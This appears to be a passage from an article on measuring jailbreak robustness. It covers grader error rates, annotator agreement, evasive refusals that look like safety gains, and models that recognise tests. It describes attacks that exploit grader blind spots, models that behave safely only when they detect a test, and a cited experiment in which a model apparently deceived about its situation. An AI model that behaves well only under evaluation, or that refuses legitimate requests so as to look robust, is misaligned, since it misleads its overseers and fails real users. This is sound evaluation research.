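Even if the same testers attack both versions of a model equally hard, a grader must decide which attacks succeeded, and the grader's mistakes can create a false robustness gain or hide a real one. A model can also lower its attack success rate just by refusing more often. The grader will correctly record fewer successful attacks, but people with legitimate questions will get fewer answers.

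### How a grader's mistakes change the result

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the grader marks as successes, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failures. They determine the rate the developer sees:

observed ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose the film bot's grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97, and a patch cuts the true ASR per attempt from 10% to 2% (invented numbers). The observed ASR then falls from 11.7% to 4.7%. The patch has stopped 80% of the successful attacks, but the developer measures only a 60% fall, because most of the remaining "successes" are false alarms. Even if the bot never gave away an ending, the observed ASR would still be 3%.

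The opposite error occurs when the grader's accuracy changes between tests. Suppose the patch did nothing, but the testers have switched to attacks that make the bot answer in riddles, and the grader detects only half of those spoilers. The true ASR is still 10%, but with a sensitivity of 0.5 the observed ASR falls from 11.7% to 7.7%, and the developer wrongly reports a gain.

False alarms distort ASR per goal even more, because each attempt can trigger one. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, independently each time, a bot that never fails will appear to fail on 95% of goals within 100 attempts.

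### How accurate automated graders are

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated graders the same 2,080 responses. Half came from GCG attacks on two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of the researchers labelled these 1,040 by hand and counted 48 successes, a rate of 4.6%. The errors the team reports for four of the graders give these figures:

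| Grader | Successes caught, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 85% | 97.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 94% | 98.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 56% | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 27% | 95.5% | 5.6% |

Of the 58 successes that OpenAI Moderation counted, 45 were false alarms. It also missed nearly as many real successes, so its total was only a point too high. A plausible total is therefore no evidence that a grader works.

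The HarmBench classifier's accuracy also differed between the two models, as in the riddle example. It caught 17 of the 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. Its labels gave an ASR of 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3, a fall of more than half, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look much worse than Llama 2 because it classifies responses without the requests and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. These results depend on one person's labels, and the difference in the HarmBench classifier's accuracy between the models could be chance, but the answers it missed show how such a difference can arise.

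Beyer and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues on OpenAI's o1. With an automated grader, o1 resisted about 87.5% of a set of jailbreaks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 78.9%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. When people graded the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The automated grader had underestimated Claude by 11 points and o1 by fewer than five.

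Developers can't safely reuse a grader's error rates from another study. Yuan and colleagues had five people check a sample of 200 responses that the HarmBench classifier had graded. Against the majority vote, the classifier's sensitivity was 93% and its specificity 75%, compared with 56% and 99% in the table. The specificity may be lower because Yuan's program had used this classifier to select its attack methods, which favours methods that trigger false alarms.

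### Attacks that benefit from the grader's errors

Because automated attackers can learn to exploit the scoring, as the phrase-repeating one did, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

A grader's errors can also inflate an attack's measured success rate even when the attack does not adapt to the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five kinds of attack on four open models. Of 6,642 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, human labellers judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes random changes to the letters of a request and may try up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The very high success rate that Feng and colleagues recorded for an attack of this type may therefore include some false alarms.

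The researchers then tried four other graders on a set of these responses, half of them harmful. On average, the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip. This understates their overall accuracy, because the set contained only responses that one grader had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. In the data from Wan and colleagues, all eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. But 39 of the 48 successes were among the other 112, so a grader can be right about nearly all responses and still be unreliable on the ones that determine the ASR.

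A majority vote among several graders doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other graders misjudged a response, the remaining one usually did too.

### How often people agree

Human labels are the usual standard for testing automated graders, but people disagree as well. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce:

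kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an early Anthropic study, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers rate how successful each of 1,000 attacks was. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to yes or no. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful" for the attackers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

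Some newer studies report much better agreement. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators who labelled 100 jailbreak results reached a kappa of 0.86. But agreement depends heavily on the subject. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) asked people with experience of disability to judge whether answers about disability were harmful, and the average kappa was 0.31. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping and lowest on pity, where kappa was 0.09.

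Kappa is hard to interpret when successful attacks are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of a film bot's 1,000 answers as spoilers, with 10 answers marked by both. They agree on 98% of the answers, but kappa is only 0.49 because two people who marked so few answers would agree on 96% by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports percentage agreement as well as chance-corrected measures.

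Papers should also report agreement between raters separately for each model. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated answers from four models. Their agreement was 0.82 for GPT-4o but 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on a measure similar to kappa. Claude's answers may have been harder to judge, or most of them may have received the same rating, which would also lower the measure.

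### Getting better labels

Rushed or poorly trained annotators make more mistakes, but even careful ones may be influenced by their expectations. Someone who knows that an answer came from the patched model may judge it more leniently. In blind double labelling, two people therefore judge each answer independently, without knowing which version produced it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, also hid the automated scores from its annotators. They had a separate label for incomplete or malformed actions, so a failed attempt to do something harmful didn't count as safe.

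Kim and colleagues had two people label each of 525 answers, and they disagreed on 143 (27%). A separate rater, who wasn't told which model had written each answer, judged 57 of the disputed answers harmful. The harm rate was 17.5% among the answers the annotators agreed on and 23.6% among all the answers. A developer who adjudicated disputes for the old model but dropped them for the new one could therefore report a harm rate about a quarter lower, even if the new model were no safer.

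*SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety test, had two people label 500 prompts and found that they agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4% of cases. It then used one annotator for each of the remaining 10,254 prompts, which took about half the work of labelling every prompt twice.

A developer can save more by having people audit an automated grader. The audit has to include answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged, since checking only flagged answers can't reveal missed attacks. Suppose the grader flags 474 of the patched film bot's 10,000 answers. Auditors check a random 200 of these and find that 76 are real spoilers. They also check 1,000 of the answers it passed and find two more. Scaled up, that makes about 180 spoilers among the flagged answers and 19 among the rest, or a true ASR of about 2%. (These numbers are invented, and with only two missed spoilers the estimate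 is rough.)

If the developer already knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the earlier formula can be rearranged:

true ASR = [observed ASR − (1 − specificity)] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction works only if the error rates are up to date. In the riddle example, the observed ASR fell to 7.7% because sensitivity had dropped to 0.5. Correcting it with the old sensitivity of 0.9 gives 5.4%, which makes the false gain larger. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking perhaps 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence.

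The formula also doesn't define what counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the criterion, meaning the behaviour the tester wants to detect, from the grader, which is often a poor stand-in for it. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The cutoff also affects the result. When a grader scored the same answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. A comparison needs the same criterion and cutoff for both versions of a model.

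### Gains that come from refusing more

Evasiveness can be mistaken for robustness. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues tested a system that generated 16 answers to each message and showed the tester the two that another model rated least harmful. It was the hardest of their systems to break, but they suspected this was because its answers tended to be evasive.

Testers can detect over-refusal by pairing each attack with a legitimate request that resembles it in subject and form. If an attack asks the film bot to play an usher who gives away the ending, the legitimate request might ask it to play an usher who says whether the film is suitable for children. A patched bot that refuses both may have learned to refuse requests that mention ushers rather than requests for spoilers.

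The requests used to test for extra refusals have to be clearly legitimate. Beyer and colleagues contrast asking how to pop a balloon by stabbing it, which is harmless, with asking for help writing a fake phishing email to learn the warning signs. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether a model should help with the second, so refusing it isn't clearly a mistake. These tests take fairly little compute because each request needs only one answer, whereas a jailbreak may take hundreds of attempts.

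The problem is especially hard in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much of the same information. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, deals with this. Its testers write each topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Graders judge the request before they read the answer, since a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. Refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure.

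In September 2026, the company tested six models on 1,849 prompts for cyber misuse. The worst, an open-weight model, gave a harmful answer 44% of the time, and the two best did so less than 1% of the time. Those rates alone don't show whether the two best models also refuse to help people trying to protect their own networks.

### Comparing models at equal refusal rates

If a filter has an adjustable threshold, the developer can set it so that the old and new versions refuse the same share of legitimate requests, then compare their ASRs. Here is an invented example for the film bot:

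| Version | ASR when it refuses 2% of legitimate requests | ASR when it refuses 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 20% | 11% |
| New filter | 18% | 10% |

Suppose the old filter has a refusal rate of 2%, the new one has a rate of 6%, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 20% to 10%. The developer could have got almost all of this apparent improvement by making the old filter stricter. At equal refusal rates, the new filter is better by only one or two percentage points. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem in their rapid-response experiments by keeping refusal rates roughly constant.

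A model without a filter has no threshold to adjust, but the developer can test each version with several system prompts, from permissive to strict, and compare the results at matching refusal rates. If the rates can't be matched, the new version should do at least as well as the old one on legitimate requests, which can be difficult to establish. The 2024 paper on o1 reported that the model was both harder to jailbreak and less prone to over-refusal. Beyer and colleagues estimated that o1 had answered 232 of 250 harmless requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222, a difference that chance could explain. They accept the paper's overall conclusion only because it also had larger internal tests.

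Some recent gains pass this check, since neither OpenAI's IH-Challenge training nor Anthropic's newest filter noticeably increased refusals of harmless requests.

A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic can hide a high rate among the people most affected. If one request in 1,000 were a legitimate question about hazardous chemistry and a filter refused half of those, it would refuse only 0.05% of all traffic, but a chemist would find it almost useless. The legitimate requests in a test should therefore cover subjects close to those of the attacks.

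### Models that recognise a test

A model might also resist an attack because it recognises that it is being tested. The developer wants it to recognise the attack itself, which should also work against real attackers. A model that behaves well only during tests will fail in real use, and better grading can't reveal this because its answers in the test are harmless.

Suppose the film bot gives away the ending in 10% of real attacks but never when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises one test in ten and the new version recognises half of them, the measured attack success rate falls from 9% to 5%, although customers see no improvement. In practice, more capable models may well be better at recognising tests, which would make newer versions look more robust than they are.

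The evidence that models can adapt in this way is stronger than the evidence about how much it affects attack tests. Beyer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model changed its answers to suit a made-up description of its situation, apparently to deceive. The experiment didn't measure resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injections, so it can't show how much of any robustness gain comes from recognising tests. Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers may eventually need to examine what happens inside models instead of relying on their answers.

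A model can respond to signs of a test without being deceptive. The models that refused AdvBench's requests but answered the rewritten versions may have been reacting to the familiar wording of the originals. The success of the simulation attack in Gray Swan's competition suggests that recognizing a test may also make a model less careful.

Developers could measure the effect of test recognition by running the same attacks in two settings, one obviously artificial and the other built from realistic files, names and email histories. If the new version resists far more attacks in the artificial setting than in the realistic one, and the old version doesn't, part of the new version's apparent gain probably comes from recognising the test.
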